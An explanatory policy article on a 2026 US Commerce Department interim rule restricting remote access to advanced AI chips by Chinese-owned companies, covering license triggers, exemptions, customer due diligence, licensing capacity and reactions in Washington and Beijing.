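The rule requires a license if an operator buys chips for local customers and starts renting them to a Chinese company a month later, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the license, whether or not the company that now holds the chips took part in the original purchase. If the requirement applied only on the day of shipment, operators could easily avoid it by changing the use later.

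### Recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar cites TikTok's local operations as an example of a business that could benefit. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is in Beijing.

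Choosing videos for teenagers is a poor reason to restrict a data center, and without the exemption the rule would have disrupted apps that hundreds of millions of people use. But the exemption depends on what the chips compute, which the operator of a data center usually can't see. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and ByteDance does both kinds of work on a large scale.

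A Chinese company could therefore rent several thousand chips for recommendations and secretly use some of them for something else. BIS would have to look at the company's own records to find out. Measurements of electricity use and network traffic might help, because training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of people using the app. The distinction is also becoming less clear as companies build recommendation systems that resemble language models.

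### The deadline for existing customers

Data centers that provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

This penalty is unusual, since under the EAR a missing license normally leads to fines or prison. BIS may have chosen it because the agency has less authority over an arrangement that continues unchanged. The chips have already arrived, and if their use and user stay the same, it is hard to identify a new transfer. The threat may still work, because a data center that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

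The operator must obtain the license within the 90 days, so applying in time is not enough. If BIS takes four months to decide, an operator with an acceptable customer would still have to suspend the service or risk losing its supply of chips.

### Investigating the tenant

Under the rule, data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. Garekar writes that data centers in Singapore will have to check that their clients are not shell companies or subsidiaries with Chinese parents.

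This duty covers more than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Beijing firm owns 20 percent of a Singapore company, the company probably does not count as Chinese, but the data center's operator still has to know about the stake. The operator must also know if a businesswoman in Shenzhen personally owns a firm in Kuala Lumpur, even though the headquarters test may not cover that firm.

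The rule also covers indirect access. If a cloud company in Singapore rents 800 H100s from the data center in Johor and resells all the computing time to the Hangzhou company, the data center is still providing that time to the Hangzhou company. The operator therefore needs to know who its customers' customers are. It will probably add a contract clause that forbids reselling above the threshold and requires the tenant to disclose who uses the chips.

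A shell company can sign such a contract. It may even be easier to hide behind a shell when renting than when buying, because the tenant needs only a bank account and a login, not a warehouse, an import license or a power supply. But the data center deals with the tenant every day, so it can notice that the engineers who ask for help write from Hangzhou, or that most logins come through the same Chinese network. A distributor that sells a server and never hears from the buyer again does not get these clues.

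The table shows how the two requirements apply to 100 servers with 800 H100s, ordered after November 19, 2026. In every row, the company that places the order has no Chinese parent.

| Buyer and use | License for the destination | License under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor, for local customers | Yes | No |
| Microsoft in Johor, for local customers | No, with reports | No |
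| Microsoft in Johor, all rented to the Hangzhou company | No, with reports | Yes |
| German company in Frankfurt, all rented to the Hangzhou company | No | Yes |
| German company in Frankfurt, 90 servers rented to the Hangzhou company | No | No |
| German company in Frankfurt, all rented to a shell acting for the Hangzhou company | No | Yes, if the seller has "knowledge" |

The third row qualifies the complaint about special treatment for American cloud companies. They can install chips in Southeast Asia more easily than their local competitors can, but both need the same license to rent chips to Chinese companies on a large scale. The last row has the same weakness as the headquarters test. If the seller and the data center both believe the shell company, nobody will apply for a license, and perhaps neither will have violated § 744.24.

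### The dispute over earlier rentals

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. The operators seem to have the better case, because BIS had twice told the public that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. Garekar and *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) both report that supplying it to Chinese companies was not illegal before the rule.

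The headquarters test might give BIS a counterargument in some cases, because it requires a license when chips are destined for a Chinese company. If an operator bought 10,000 chips under a contract to rent them all to a company in Beijing for five years, BIS could argue that the chips were destined for that company from the start. The argument is much weaker if the operator bought the chips for general use and found a Chinese tenant later.

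If chips that are still running were sold unlawfully, General Prohibition 10 could prevent anyone who knows of the violation from repairing or reselling the servers. The protection that data center operators received in May 2026 lasts only until further notice.

### Chip foundries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a. The change applies to chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized and are located, or have their ultimate parent, in certain countries. BIS says it reduced the ways to overcome the presumption so that it can oversee companies from places where AI chips require a license when those companies use factories in third countries.

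Chinese designers are the main target, since the original rule let them use foundries such as TSMC if the finished package had few enough transistors. But exports of AI chips to Singapore now also require a license. Previously, the eight-month-old Singapore startup in the earlier example could have its video processor made if TSMC packaged it and counted the transistors. It may no longer have that option, even if the chip really is a video processor.

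The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, the provisions removed with it include several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights that developers of certain advanced AI models keep secret. The rescission also ends the worldwide license requirement. BIS kept the exception for shipments used to develop and manufacture chips, and it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Without that reach, a server built in Taiwan and shipped to Johor might have fallen outside the EAR.

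The rescission resolves some of the confusion that began in May 2025. Sellers no longer have to work out which half of a paragraph BIS enforces. The worldwide license requirement that made the presumption important for foundries has ended, so the presumption probably matters most where the destination or the customer still triggers a license. This includes Singapore, where it had been unclear whether a front company without a Chinese parent needed a license for its dies. The rescission cannot settle whether sales to Chinese subsidiaries were lawful while the old rule remained in the regulations.

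### Who wrote the rule and who has to run it

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at Treasury and at the National Security Council, which advises the president, directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

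Treasury has long experience with financial sanctions, which also require companies to investigate hidden owners, so it has some reason to be involved. But BIS has the specialists in chips and licensing, and it must now interpret a rule that others drafted. Exporters will ask it what counts as a linked data center or a recommender system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the trade negotiations with China, so some companies may wonder how permanent the rule is.

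BIS will also have to process the licenses, and there is reason to doubt that it can do so quickly. In April 2026, it postponed a deadline for chip designers partly because it needed more time to process their applications, and a lapse in government funding stopped most of its licensing in the fall of 2025. The new work includes sales to non-American companies in five countries and existing services that must all have licenses by the same day in February. At the price in the EarthMade case, 100 servers cost about $28 million, and an operator may pay interest on that sum while it waits for a license.

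Slow licensing would hurt honest buyers most, because smugglers can switch to a country that needs no license. BIS could reduce the delay by giving reliable operators a single approval that covers many shipments, and the talks with Singapore may lead to something like this. Some companies are waiting to see what changes. Ang quotes the Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty, a data center company, as saying "It's still an interim rule".

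### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, supported the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. That fairly describes what Chinese companies gained, although BIS itself had publicly described the chip-rental loophole since 2009.

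The day after the release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's laws to conduct in another. The rule does this, since it can require a German company to seek US permission before renting Taiwanese-made computers to a Chinese customer. The United States justifies this on the grounds that the chips depend on American technology and that the customer could use them to develop weapons wherever the chips are located.

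In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry went further, saying that the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders. The ministry asked for talks but said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. Stanciuc notes that this came days before Xi Jinping was to host President Trump in Shenzhen.

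Such threats from China have worked before. In October 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, and BIS suspended that rule a month later. The United States could trade away the remote access rule in the same way, and BIS will have to revisit the text anyway because it is an interim rule. The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both run until January 10, 2027, and public comments on the remote access rule are due nine days later.
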